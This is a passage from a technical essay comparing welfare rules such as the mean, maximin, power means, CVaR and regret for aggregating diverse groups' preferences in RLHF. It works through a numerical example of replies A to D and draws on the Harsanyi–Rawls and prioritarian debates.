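But for the same reason, the lemma cannot hold in general. Suppose in our example that $\beta = 1$, each point of satisfaction is worth one unit of reward, and the reference policy gives all three replies equally often. The entropy is then 0.71 for the minority and 0.64 for the majority, and the minority does have the lower reward. If we raise all the minority's rewards by 10, the majority has the lower reward whichever reply the assistant gives. But the entropies don't change, so the lemma still implies, wrongly, that the minority has the lower reward.

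The proof goes wrong in two places. With the KL penalty included, group $u$'s reward under a policy $\pi$ equals

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_u(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\nu_u(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The proof drops $\log Z_u(x)$, although this term can differ between groups. It then treats the average of $-\log \nu_u$ over replies from the maximin policy as the entropy of $\nu_u$, but that entropy is an average over replies from $\nu_u$ itself. Requiring every group to have the same $Z_u(x)$ would fix only the first step and would amount to choosing a zero point for each group's scale.

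A developer who relied on the lemma could mistake indecision for disadvantage. A group that rates all three replies at 9 has the highest possible entropy, although any of the replies would please it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asks what training on combined preferences measures when several replies to a prompt are acceptable. Raters may also lack a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that how far answers reflect stable preferences depends on the task, the content and the rater, and that researchers lack tools to assess this. Or a group may contain two factions whose strong preferences cancel out. Some members of such a group may be badly served, but the developer would have to divide the group further to find them.

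The same mistake can occur in training that concentrates on the group whose choices are hardest to predict. If a group splits evenly on every comparison, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.69. For a group that favours one reply 95% of the time, the loss can be as low as 0.20. Training would focus most on the evenly split group even if the model's predictions for that group could not be improved.

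### Measuring satisfaction against a benchmark

One way to set a zero is to measure each group's satisfaction against a benchmark. The benchmark could be the best available reply, which in the example is worth 9 to the majority and 5 to the minority. Decision theorists call the shortfall from the best available option regret. The developer could instead measure each group's gain over a typical reply from the reference policy. Suppose that reply is worth 4 to the majority and 1 to the minority.

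| Measure (majority, minority) | A | B | C | Rule | Selected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from the group's best reply | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | Minimize the largest | B |
| Gain over the reference reply | 5, 1 | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | Maximize the smallest | B |
| Percentage of the group's best score | 100, 40 | 89, 80 | 56, 100 | Maximize the smallest | B |

The percentages in the last row correspond to the measure that Brodkey and colleagues use. They depend on the zero of a group's satisfaction scale but not on its unit. Brodkey and colleagues fix the zero by assuming that everyone's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

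If scores mean the same thing for everyone, as our example assumes, raw scores are the natural choice for anyone who wants to help the least satisfied people. Choosing B then leaves minority users at 4 when they could have 5, and uncertainty about the scale cannot justify that choice. A developer who still prefers B needs a different ethical reason, such as the view that each group has a claim to an outcome close to its own best.

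Regret has a practical advantage when some of the measured loss is unavoidable. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a model must predict two sources of data with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. Predicting 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.04 on the first source and 0.29 on the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimizing the worst error selects 0.6, although most of the error on the second source is noise that no prediction can remove. Minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3, because it is at most 0.03 worse than 0.6 on either source, whereas 0.6 is 0.21 worse than 0.3 on the first.

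An experiment in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) supports this reasoning. It used a dataset of celebrity photographs. When some groups had noisier data, a method designed to minimize regret achieved lower group regret than group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss. Without the added noise, the regret method did slightly worse than group DRO.

Regret also gives no weight to cases that no policy can improve. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which studies how software agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners, recommends using regret partly for this reason. If one group rates every reply at 1, maximin on raw scores ranks all the replies equally, while regret ranks them by the other groups' ratings. But the first group's regret is zero for every reply, so a developer who looks only at regret will not notice that this group needs a better reply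 than any on the list.

A more serious objection is that regret depends on options that nobody selects. If we add a reply D worth 2 to the majority and 9 to the minority, the minority's largest possible shortfall becomes much greater. The largest shortfalls are then 7 for A, 5 for B, 4 for C and 7 for D, so the rule switches from B to C, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge a related problem. In one of their examples, an option with errors of 0.5 for the first group and 0.9 for the second beats one with errors of slightly more than 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. This happens because a third option has no error for the first group but an error of 1 for the second.

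Measuring gains over the reference policy avoids this dependence on other replies. It shows whether feedback training has helped or harmed each group, and raters can compare the old and new replies directly. But it does not account for existing inequality, since a rise from 1 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 7 to 10. A group already almost perfectly served by the reference policy would appear worst off because it has little left to gain.

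Kitagawa and colleagues propose a less extreme use of regret, which they illustrate with a German mentoring programme. The programme improved the job prospects of the most disadvantaged adolescents but worsened those of the others. Their method raises each group's regret to a power $\alpha$ and minimizes the average across the population. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as the mean rule, and it offers mentoring to everyone. The most disadvantaged group then has no regret and the others have 0.22. With $\alpha = 2$, it offers mentoring to 88% of adolescents, and the regrets become 0.08 and 0.19. In the example with 100 users, the method selects A when $\alpha = 1$ and B when $\alpha$ is above about 1.5.

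### Scale and translation independence

Park and colleagues discuss two ways a rule can be insensitive to how rewards are measured. A scale-independent rule makes the same choice if everyone's rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, and a translation-independent rule makes the same choice if the same number is added to everyone's rewards.

The rule that Park and colleagues use is translation independent but not scale independent. It maximizes

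$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is person $i$'s reward, $N$ is the number of people, and a more negative $\alpha$ gives more weight to the worse off. With $\alpha = -0.1$, it selects A in the example. If the developer records the same satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100, it selects B.

The rules that Zhong and colleagues study, including the geometric mean, are scale independent but in general not translation independent. For example, across the 100 users, the geometric mean selects B on the original scores but A if everyone's scores rise by 10. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to all rewards because their formulas require positive values, and they note that different constants can lead to different policies.

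Neither property protects against a mistake about one group's scale, because both concern changes to everyone's rewards at once. Park and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, Nash bargaining, which subtracts each person's lowest reward and multiplies the results. Changing the zero or the unit for one person or group doesn't change its choice. If each group counts once, B scores $3 \times 2 = 6$, while A and C score 0 because each is one group's least favourite. But the choice depends on each group's lowest-rated reply, so adding a reply that nobody wants can change it.

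A developer who cannot decide on a unit can test how much the choice matters. On raw scores, maximin switches from C to B if one minority point is worth more than 1.25 majority points. Both the largest-shortfall rule and the smallest-gain rule select B as long as a minority point is worth between one third of a majority point and four majority points.

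## The rules compared on one example

Suppose a developer counts each of the 100 users once and trusts the scale from 0 to 10. The developer still has to choose a welfare rule, and different rules can select A, B or C from the same scores. Below, $u_i$ is user $i$'s satisfaction with a reply, $n$ is the number of users, and $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ are those scores in ascending order.

### Formulas and results

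The mean rule maximizes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$, and maximin maximizes the lowest score, $u_{(1)}$. Maximin therefore ranks C equal to a reply worth 7 to the majority and 5 to the minority. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the lowest scores, then the second lowest, and so on until it finds a difference, so it ranks the new reply above C.

Priority weighting needs a number for the strength of the priority. The British economist Tony Atkinson provided one in 1970, in a paper on income inequality whose method Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson’s Measure of Inequality*, explains for students and officials. Atkinson imagined an independent judge who looks at an unequal distribution and names the income that would be just as good if everyone had it. Applied to satisfaction, this "equally distributed equivalent" is

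$$W_\varepsilon = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is the judge's inequality aversion. Mathematicians call the formula a power mean with exponent $1-\varepsilon$. It gives the mean when $\varepsilon = 0$ and approaches the lowest score as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula would divide by zero, but its values on either side approach the geometric mean, $(u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n)^{1/n}$. Maximizing this is the same as maximizing the product of everyone's scores, which social choice theorists call Nash welfare.

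The notation differs between the original papers. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use $\alpha$ for inequality aversion, while Zhong and colleagues use it for the exponent. Setting $\alpha = 0$ therefore gives the mean in the first paper and the geometric mean in the second.

Two more rules depend on people's ranks. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score of the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of users:

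$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{k=1}^{\alpha n} u_{(k)}$$

A rank-weighted sum is $\sum_k w_k u_{(k)}$, where the weights add up to 1 and never increase from the worst-served user to the best-served. The version in the table uses weights proportional to 100 for the worst-served user, 99 for the next, and so on down to 1 for the best-served. As Creedy notes, a welfare function with weights of this kind underlies the Gini index, the most widely used measure of income inequality.

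| Rule | A | B | C | Selected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ($\varepsilon = 0$) | 7.60 | 7.20 | 5.00 | A |
| Geometric mean ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 6.66 | 6.96 | 5.00 | B |
| Power mean, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 5.29 | 6.67 | 5.00 | B |
| Power mean, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 2.39 | 4.78 | 5.00 | C |
| Rank-weighted sum | 6.49 | 6.57 | 5.00 | B |
| CVaR, worst half | 6.20 | 6.40 | 5.00 | B |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | C |
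| Maximin and leximin | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | C |

The power mean selects A when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.65, B from there to about 8.1, and C above that. CVaR selects A if it averages over more than 60% of users, B if it averages over between 27% and 60%, and C if it averages over fewer than 27%.

B does well because it gives the minority most of what they would gain under C, with a much smaller loss to the majority. Moving from A to B takes 80 points of satisfaction from the majority and gives 40 to the minority. Moving from B to C takes another 240 points and gives only 20, so a developer would have to give very strong priority to the worse served to prefer C to B.

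### What a value of epsilon means

Atkinson explained $\varepsilon$ with a leaky bucket that carries a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one but loses some of it on the way. If the richer person has twice the poorer person's income, a judge with $\varepsilon = 1$ approves the transfer as long as at least 50 cents arrive. Creedy calculates that with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, at least 87 cents must arrive. With $\varepsilon = 2$, 25 cents is enough, and with $\varepsilon = 8.1$, where C overtakes B, less than half a cent is enough.

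The Atkinson index turns the same formula into a measure of inequality:

$$I_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{W_\varepsilon}{\bar{u}}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the mean. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the index is 0.30 for A, 0.07 for B and 0 for C, so a judge with that $\varepsilon$ would give up 30% of A's total satisfaction to have the rest spread equally. The index should not be used alone to select replies, because a reply that everyone rated 1 would also have an index of 0. The welfare rule therefore multiplies the mean by $1 - I_\varepsilon$.

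Few people could name their own $\varepsilon$, but a developer can infer it from simpler choices. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes a question designed at LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The respondent imagines running a company that expects a million user sessions a week, with 95% of them coming from the more active half of its users. Engineers can reduce that share to 70%, but the total will fall, and the respondent gives the lowest total they would accept. By Atkinson's formula, an answer of 900,000 implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.22, which selects A in our example, while an answer of 500,000 implies about 0.95, which selects B. People may feel differently about unequal satisfaction than about unequal website use, so a developer would do better to ask about satisfaction with replies.

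The choice of $\varepsilon$ can also make little difference. Bakker and colleagues used Atkinson's formula to help small groups in the UK find common ground on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements, a reward model predicted each participant's agreement with each one, and the system selected the statement with the highest welfare. When they compared welfare rules, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement. This may be because the rules select different statements only when the options force a trade-off, and a model trained to write consensus statements may produce few candidates that please one side at the other's expense.

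### The axioms behind power means

Power means are more than a convenient family of formulas. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives them from a list of requirements, most of them standard in welfare economics:

- Monotonicity: if someone gains and nobody loses, welfare rises.
- Symmetry: welfare does not depend on who has which score.
- Continuity: very small changes in scores cannot make welfare jump.
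- Independence of unconcerned people: those who are equally satisfied with two options do not affect the choice between them.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number does not change the ranking of options.

A rule that meets all five requirements must rank options by a sum of powers or logarithms of people's scores. If we also require that doubling every score doubles welfare, and that welfare is 1 when everyone's score is 1, then welfare is a power mean of the scores.

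These requirements still allow rules that favour the better served, such as a power mean with an exponent of 2, which squares people's scores before averaging them. As the exponent grows, these rules approach maximax, which counts only the best-served person. *Optimal Voting* (2026) treats maximax mainly as a model of unfairness. The Pigou-Dalton principle excludes all these rules. In Cousins's version, if the average stays the same and nobody's score moves further from it, welfare must not fall. For instance, replacing scores of 9 and 3 with 8 and 4 cannot lower welfare. Under this principle, the exponent can be at most 1, so $\varepsilon$ cannot be negative.

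Park and colleagues derive the logarithmic rule described in the previous section in a similar way, but they require translation independence instead of independence of common scale. Both families of rules approach maximin at one extreme.

The other rules in the table each break at least one requirement. Maximin and CVaR fail monotonicity, because a gain for someone outside the worst-served fraction doesn't raise a reply's score. Leximin fails continuity. It ranks C above a reply that leaves one user at 4.999 and everyone else at 10, but if that user's score rises to 5, the other reply becomes strictly better without the two ever tying.

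Rank-weighted sums fail independence of unconcerned people. Suppose the weights for three people are 3, 2 and 1, from worst served to best. One option gives two of them scores of 2 and 10, and the other gives them 5 each. If the third person scores 0 under both options, the equal option wins by 15 to 14. If the third person scores 10 under both, the unequal option wins by 36 to 35. Someone who thinks a person's relative position matters may accept this, but an auditor should know that adding unaffected users to the data can change the result.

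Training programs usually minimize losses instead of maximizing satisfaction, and Cousins warns that a developer cannot convert one into the other just by changing the sign. If a user's loss is 10 minus satisfaction, the losses at B are 2 for the majority and 6 for the minority. Minimizing the average squared loss then makes a small gain for a minority user count three times as much as the same gain for a majority user, while maximizing the geometric mean of satisfaction makes it count twice as much. The mean and maximin are exceptions, because they give the same ranking whether the developer uses losses or satisfaction.

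### What the rules need from the data

Rules that satisfy the same axioms can need very different amounts of data. Cousins shows that the geometric mean is hard to estimate when one group is rarely satisfied. Suppose each reply scores 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. The majority, 80% of users, is satisfied with every reply, and the minority, 20%, with one reply in 100. The geometric mean, weighted by group size, is $0.01^{0.2}$, or about 0.40. If a developer collects 100 ratings from the minority, there is a 37% chance that all of them are 0. The estimated geometric mean is then 0, while the estimated arithmetic mean is off by only 0.002. The problem gets worse as the group's share shrinks, and Cousins proves that no fixed sample size is enough for every case.

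A more basic problem is that a developer with only one anonymous comparison per rater cannot tell how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues point out that rules that favour broadly acceptable replies cannot work with such data, since universal indifference looks the same as an even split between strong opposing preferences.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the raters value three replies at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons are tied for every pair, so training might settle on a reply that is worth nothing to half the population. If the developer knows which half gave each answer, the geometric mean and maximin both select the middle reply. The mean is 0.5 for all three replies, so the mean rule does not distinguish between them. Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which asking raters for the best of three replies,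 instead of the better of two, reveals almost everything about how preferences vary, under certain assumptions about the structure of those preferences.

### Rules as weights

Each of these rules gives some people's gains more weight than others'. Under the power mean, a small gain for user $i$ has weight proportional to $u_i^{-\varepsilon}$. At B with $\varepsilon = 2$, this weight is 1/16 for a minority user and 1/64 for a majority user, so the minority user's gain counts four times as much.

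| Rule | Weight of a minority user relative to a majority user, at A | At B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-weighted sum (average over each group) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Geometric mean ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 4.5 | 2 |
| Power mean, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 20.3 | 4 |
| Maximin | All the weight | All the weight |

With the power mean, the weight on the minority falls as its satisfaction catches up. Rank weights stay the same until somebody changes places.

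A developer could instead fix the weights in advance and maximize a weighted sum. If each minority user counts $k$ times as much as each majority user, A wins when $k$ is below 2, B when it is between 2 and 12, and C when it is above 12. So for these three replies, each rule in the table makes the same choice as a weighted sum with some fixed $k$.

That stops being true if we add reply D, worth 2 to the majority and 9 to the minority. No rule in the table would select D, which has a mean of 3.4 and serves most users badly. But B now has the highest weighted sum only up to $k = 4.8$, and D has the highest beyond that, so no value of $k$ selects C, although maximin still does.

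The mismatch disappears if the developer chooses among policies instead of single replies. A policy can give B some of the time and D the rest, and such mixtures fill the gaps between the replies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. In a set without gaps, called a convex set, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, as *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) proves for two objectives. C is not Pareto-optimal once mixtures are available, because giving B 7/11 of the time and D 4/11 of the time gives each group an average of 64/11, or about 5.82, which is more than C's 5.

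We can picture this by plotting every policy on a graph, with the majority's average satisfaction on one axis and the minority's on the other. Each choice of weights corresponds to a direction on the graph, and the best policy under those weights is the one furthest in that direction. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) extends the picture to a model's effects on many users and prompts, assuming that each user's welfare is a linear function of those effects. The policy with the highest total welfare is then the one whose effects lie furthest in the direction of users' weighted average preference.

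### Maximin with a KL penalty

When training includes the usual KL penalty, the maximin policy is exactly the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce for one fixed weighted sum of the groups' rewards, even though the worst-served group can change as the policy changes. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, derive this for a method that adjusts a model's replies as the model writes them, and the same argument works for training.

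Let $r_g$ be the reward of group $g$. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, because a weighted average can put all its weight on the lowest number but cannot go below it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes worst-case objectives in the same way, as a minimum over all weighted sums. We can therefore write the maximin objective for one prompt as

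$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\; \sum_g w_g\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent chooses the weights to make the result as low as possible. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so by the minimax theorem the result is the same whichever player moves first.

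If the opponent moves first, the weights are fixed, and what remains is ordinary RLHF with the reward $\sum_g w_g r_g$. Its solution is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\sum_g w_g r_g(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_w(x)}$$

where $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this policy into the objective leaves $\beta \log Z_w(x)$, a convex function of the weights, and the opponent selects the weights $w^*$ that minimize it. The maximin policy must be a best reply to $w^*$, since otherwise the first player could do better. The KL penalty ensures that there is only one best reply, so the maximin policy is $\pi_{w^*}$.

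For example, suppose all four replies are available, the reference policy gives each equally often, $\beta = 1$, and each point of satisfaction is worth one unit of reward. The opponent's best weights are about 0.45 for the majority and 0.55 for the minority. Ordinary RLHF with these weights gives A 17% of the time, B 33%, C 15% and D 36%, and both groups have an average satisfaction of 5.59.

Even with this result, a developer has to search for the weights that achieve maximin, because they depend on the rewards, the reference policy and $\beta$. The result also assumes that training can reach any probability distribution over replies. With many prompts, the developer must decide what the minimum applies to. Zhong and colleagues apply it to each group's average over all prompts, so one set of weights serves every prompt, and good answers on one topic can make up for bad answers on another.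 Son and colleagues instead recalculate the weights at each step of each reply.

The two groups had equal averages in the example because both had weight, and the opponent gives weight only to groups with the lowest reward. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls equal results typical of maximin solutions but notes that an efficient policy with equal results may not exist. If only A and B were available, the minority would be worse off than the majority under every policy, and maximin without a penalty would select B, which gives the majority 8 and the minority 4.

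*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) makes a stronger claim about MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to the reward models of several groups. The paper says there is always a solution with all the weight on one group, so a developer could find that group and train on its rewards alone. This is true for A, B and C, where the minority is never better off than the majority, but not once we add D. Training on the minority's rewards alone then produces D 97% of the time and leaves the majority at 2.1, while training on the majority's rewards alone leaves the minority at 2.6.

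In this example, a strong penalty concentrates the weight on one group and a weak penalty spreads it out, the opposite of what Son and colleagues report. When $\beta$ is above about 14, the policy stays so close to the reference policy that the minority remains worse off and therefore receives all the weight. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weights approach 5/11 and 6/11, and the policy approaches the mixture of B and D.

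### Averaging before or after chance

The mixture of B and D gives both groups 5.82 on average, but minority users get only 4 when the assistant gives B, and majority users get only 2 when it gives D. With C, everyone gets 5. Whether the mixture is better than C depends on whether the developer applies the welfare rule before or after the reply is picked at random.

If the developer applies the minimum before chance picks the reply, they average each group's satisfaction over the possible replies and then take the lowest average, which is 5.82 for the mixture and 5 for C. If they apply it after chance picks the reply, they take the lowest satisfaction for each reply and then average these minimums. The mixture then scores $\frac{7}{11}\times 4 + \frac{4}{11}\times 2$, or 3.27, so C wins. The mean rule gives the same answer in either order, so the order matters only when a developer gives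 priority to the worse-served groups.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models an assistant that may ask users about their preferences before it answers. The paper applies its welfare rule after chance, so the welfare of a lottery over replies is the average welfare of those replies. It proves that the assistant never needs to randomize, because at least one reply must be at least as good as the lottery.

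The policy that maximizes $W_\varepsilon$ over expected satisfaction, calculated before a reply is drawn, is often a lottery, even at moderate values of $\varepsilon$. With A, B and C available and no KL penalty, this policy gives only A up to $\varepsilon = 0.46$, mixes A and B between 0.46 and 1, gives only B from 1 to about 3.6, and then mixes B and C. A small change in $\varepsilon$ therefore changes the policy gradually, while a developer who has to pick a single reply must switch from one to another.

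The better order depends partly on how people use the assistant. Someone who sends hundreds of routine requests will experience something close to the average if the assistant draws a new reply each time, but someone who asks once about a worrying symptom gets a single draw. A developer concerned about bad replies, whoever receives them, could apply CVaR to replies instead of people.

Maximin before chance requires the search for weights described above. Maximin after chance is simpler to train. The developer scores each reply by the lowest reward any group gives it, then runs ordinary RLHF. In the example with four replies and $\beta = 1$, the resulting policy produces C 68% of the time and B 25%. The majority's reward averages 5.8 and the minority's 4.8, compared with 5.59 for both under the earlier policy. But the chance of producing a reply that one of the groups gives a reward of 2 falls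 from 52% to 7%.

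## The case for each rule

The example with 100 users shows what each welfare rule selects, but not which rule a developer should adopt. Economists and philosophers have long argued over the same question for whole societies. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls began from nearly the same thought experiment, in which people choose how to organize a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximize average welfare, while Rawls concluded that they would protect the worst off.

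### The mean and an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi published his argument in the 1950s and defended it against Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). A wealthy man who prefers capitalism because he would be poorer under socialism expresses a personal preference. For Harsanyi, it becomes a moral judgment only if the man chooses as though he had the same chance of taking anyone's place. With $n$ people, each place has a probability of $1/n$, so someone who maximizes expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility. A person choosing among our three replies this way would have an 80% chance of being in the majority and would pick A.

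Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, reaches a similar result without the thought experiment. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory. For example, someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z.
- The preferences of a moral judge obey the same axioms.
- If somebody prefers one option to another and nobody has the opposite preference, the judge prefers it too.

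The judge must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, $\sum_i a_i U_i$, with positive weights. The first two premises imply that a coin toss between two options is worth the midpoint of their values, both to each person and to the judge. The third premise makes the judge's ranking depend only on people's utilities, and only a weighted sum combines them while preserving those midpoints. If the judge also treats everyone alike, and utilities are comparable between people, the weights are equal.

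The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second premise in 1967. If two people need the only dose of a drug, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But a judge who obeys the axioms and considers the two outcomes equally good cannot consider the coin toss better than either outcome.

A more common objection is that the mean ignores how satisfaction is spread. A reply worth 5 to everyone has the same mean as one worth 10 to half the users and nothing to the rest. Harsanyi's best answer is that utility already measures how much things matter to people. Someone who pays \$5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of \$1,000 must value the \$1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the \$5, perhaps because of an urgent need. If a poor person needs money more than a rich one, their utilities reflect this, and giving the money to the poor person raises the mean more, without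 any extra weight.

This answer depends on measuring utility through choices between gambles, which raters' scores do not do. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify training for average utility, but reward models get their scale from how consistently people choose between replies. For that scale to match Harsanyi's, a rater who scores three replies at 0, 5 and 10 would have to be indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and a coin toss between the other two. Many people might prefer the middle reply. If their utility were the logarithm of their satisfaction, Harsanyi's impartial chooser would maximize the geometric mean and select B.

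### Maximin and the worst place in society

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls placed the choosers behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their social position, their talents and any basis for estimating their chances. He argued that maximin is reasonable when people cannot estimate probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and might find the worst result of any other choice intolerable. Maximin leads to his "difference principle", which judges institutions by how they treat the least advantaged. Rawls also thought people could justify a cautious choice more easily to their descendants. He argued that asking the worst off to accept less so that others can have more treats them as mere means.

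Harsanyi replied that maximin is irrational in ordinary life. Someone in New York with a tedious, badly paid job would have to turn down an excellent one in Chicago because the plane there might crash. In ethics, maximin would give the only dose of an antibiotic to a patient with terminal cancer, who would gain a few months, instead of to an otherwise healthy patient, who would be cured. Maximin puts even a trifling gain for the worst-off person ahead of other people's losses, however large those losses are and however many people bear them. If the majority in our example had a million members instead of 80, maximin would still replace B with C, taking 3 points from each of them to give 20 minority users 1 point each.

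Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi pointed out that a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change.

Harsanyi also denied that a chooser can avoid probabilities. He argued that anyone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. A defender of Rawls can reply that the veil of ignorance was never meant to model a bet. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two men disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake about decisions. Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity between people as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an impersonal point of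 view. In Rawls's view, a large total gain for others does not by itself give the worst-off person a reason to accept a loss.

Even so, Rawls's conditions fit some replies much better than others. A user might find dangerous medical advice intolerable and care little about how polished a safe answer is. But when the disagreement is about tone, majority users may care a good deal about the difference between 8 and 5.

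Harsanyi conceded that maximin is a useful approximation in fields such as taxation, because it relies less on detailed comparisons between people's utilities. Economists can often tell who is poorest without knowing how much an extra dollar matters to each person. Maximin loses most of this advantage when the data are raters' comparisons of responses, which do not show which rater is worst off.

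### Priority without a love of equality

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew wide attention to priority weighting in a 1991 lecture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) recounts, he began with a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. The family can move to a city, where the second child can get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish.

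| Choice | Healthy child | Ill child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Nagel called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit offered another reason to move, which is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off.

He also raised the "levelling-down objection" to egalitarianism. Suppose a developer makes an assistant's reply A worse for the majority until everyone's satisfaction is 2. Nobody gains, but anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must consider the change an improvement in one respect. A prioritarian does not have to, because the change only takes satisfaction away from people.

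Most egalitarians also care about total welfare, and many would reject this change overall. Some accept that it is better in one respect and don't find that absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, so egalitarians and prioritarians can rank every option identically. A developer can therefore train the same policy for either reason. The difference matters more to an auditor, who must decide whether a smaller gap between groups counts as progress when no group has gained.

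A problem with priority weighting is that it is a family of rules, and Parfit's argument does not determine which one to use. Under Atkinson's formula, Nagel should move to the city only if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.9. Someone who feels sure that he should move therefore has a rough lower limit for $\varepsilon$, and any value from there to 8.1 selects B in our example. But this limit depends on where the scale begins, and would be higher if all the numbers in Nagel's case were 10 points higher.

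Group sizes also matter. With a million majority users and $\varepsilon = 2$, the rule selects A, because small gains to so many people outweigh the minority's loss. Someone who rejects maximin because it ignores group sizes may welcome this, but the rule offers little protection to a very small minority.

### Priority when outcomes are uncertain

Prioritarians also disagree about whether to apply their rule before or after chance picks the outcome. Suppose an assistant can give two users a satisfaction of 4.9 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each user expects 5 from the coin toss. If priority weighting adds up square roots, the options score as follows:

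| Priority applied to | 4.9 each | Coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | 4.43 | 4.47 | Coin toss |
| Final outcomes | 4.43 | 3.16 | 4.9 each |

Harsanyi's theorem explains why neither answer is entirely satisfactory. If the scores are utilities, both users prefer the coin toss, so a judge who looks at final outcomes violates the third premise by overruling them. A judge who looks at expected outcomes violates the second premise by preferring the coin toss even though, by the judge's own standard, both of its possible results are worse than 4.9 each.

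Those who look at final outcomes can reply that somebody is certain to end up with 0, and that not knowing who makes this no better. Their view is harder to defend when there is only one user. It would give that person a guaranteed 2.6 instead of an even chance of 0 or 10, which averages 5, even though nobody else has a competing claim.

### Relative priority

Buchak (2022), in *Relative priority*, gives a separate ethical defence of rank-weighted sums. Buchak accepts that equal distributions are better than unequal ones with the same total but, like Parfit, denies that inequality is bad in itself. For Parfit, a person's priority depends on how well off they are in absolute terms, whereas Buchak argues that it should depend on how well off they are compared with others.

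In one of Buchak's examples, three people have utilities of 100, 200 and 300. With weights of 5 for the worst off, 3 for the next and 1 for the best off, this distribution scores 1,400, while 200 each scores 1,800. Under Parfit's view, raising someone from 100 to 200 is always worth the same, but under Buchak's it is worth more if everyone else is better off than if everyone else is worse off.

She also describes the weights by giving an importance to the best-off group of each size. If the best-off two thirds have an importance of 4/9 and the best-off third has 1/9, importance is the square of the group's share. In our example, when the 80% majority is better off, it gets a weight of 0.64 and the 20% minority gets 0.36. These are almost the same weights as in the rank-weighted sum that selected B.

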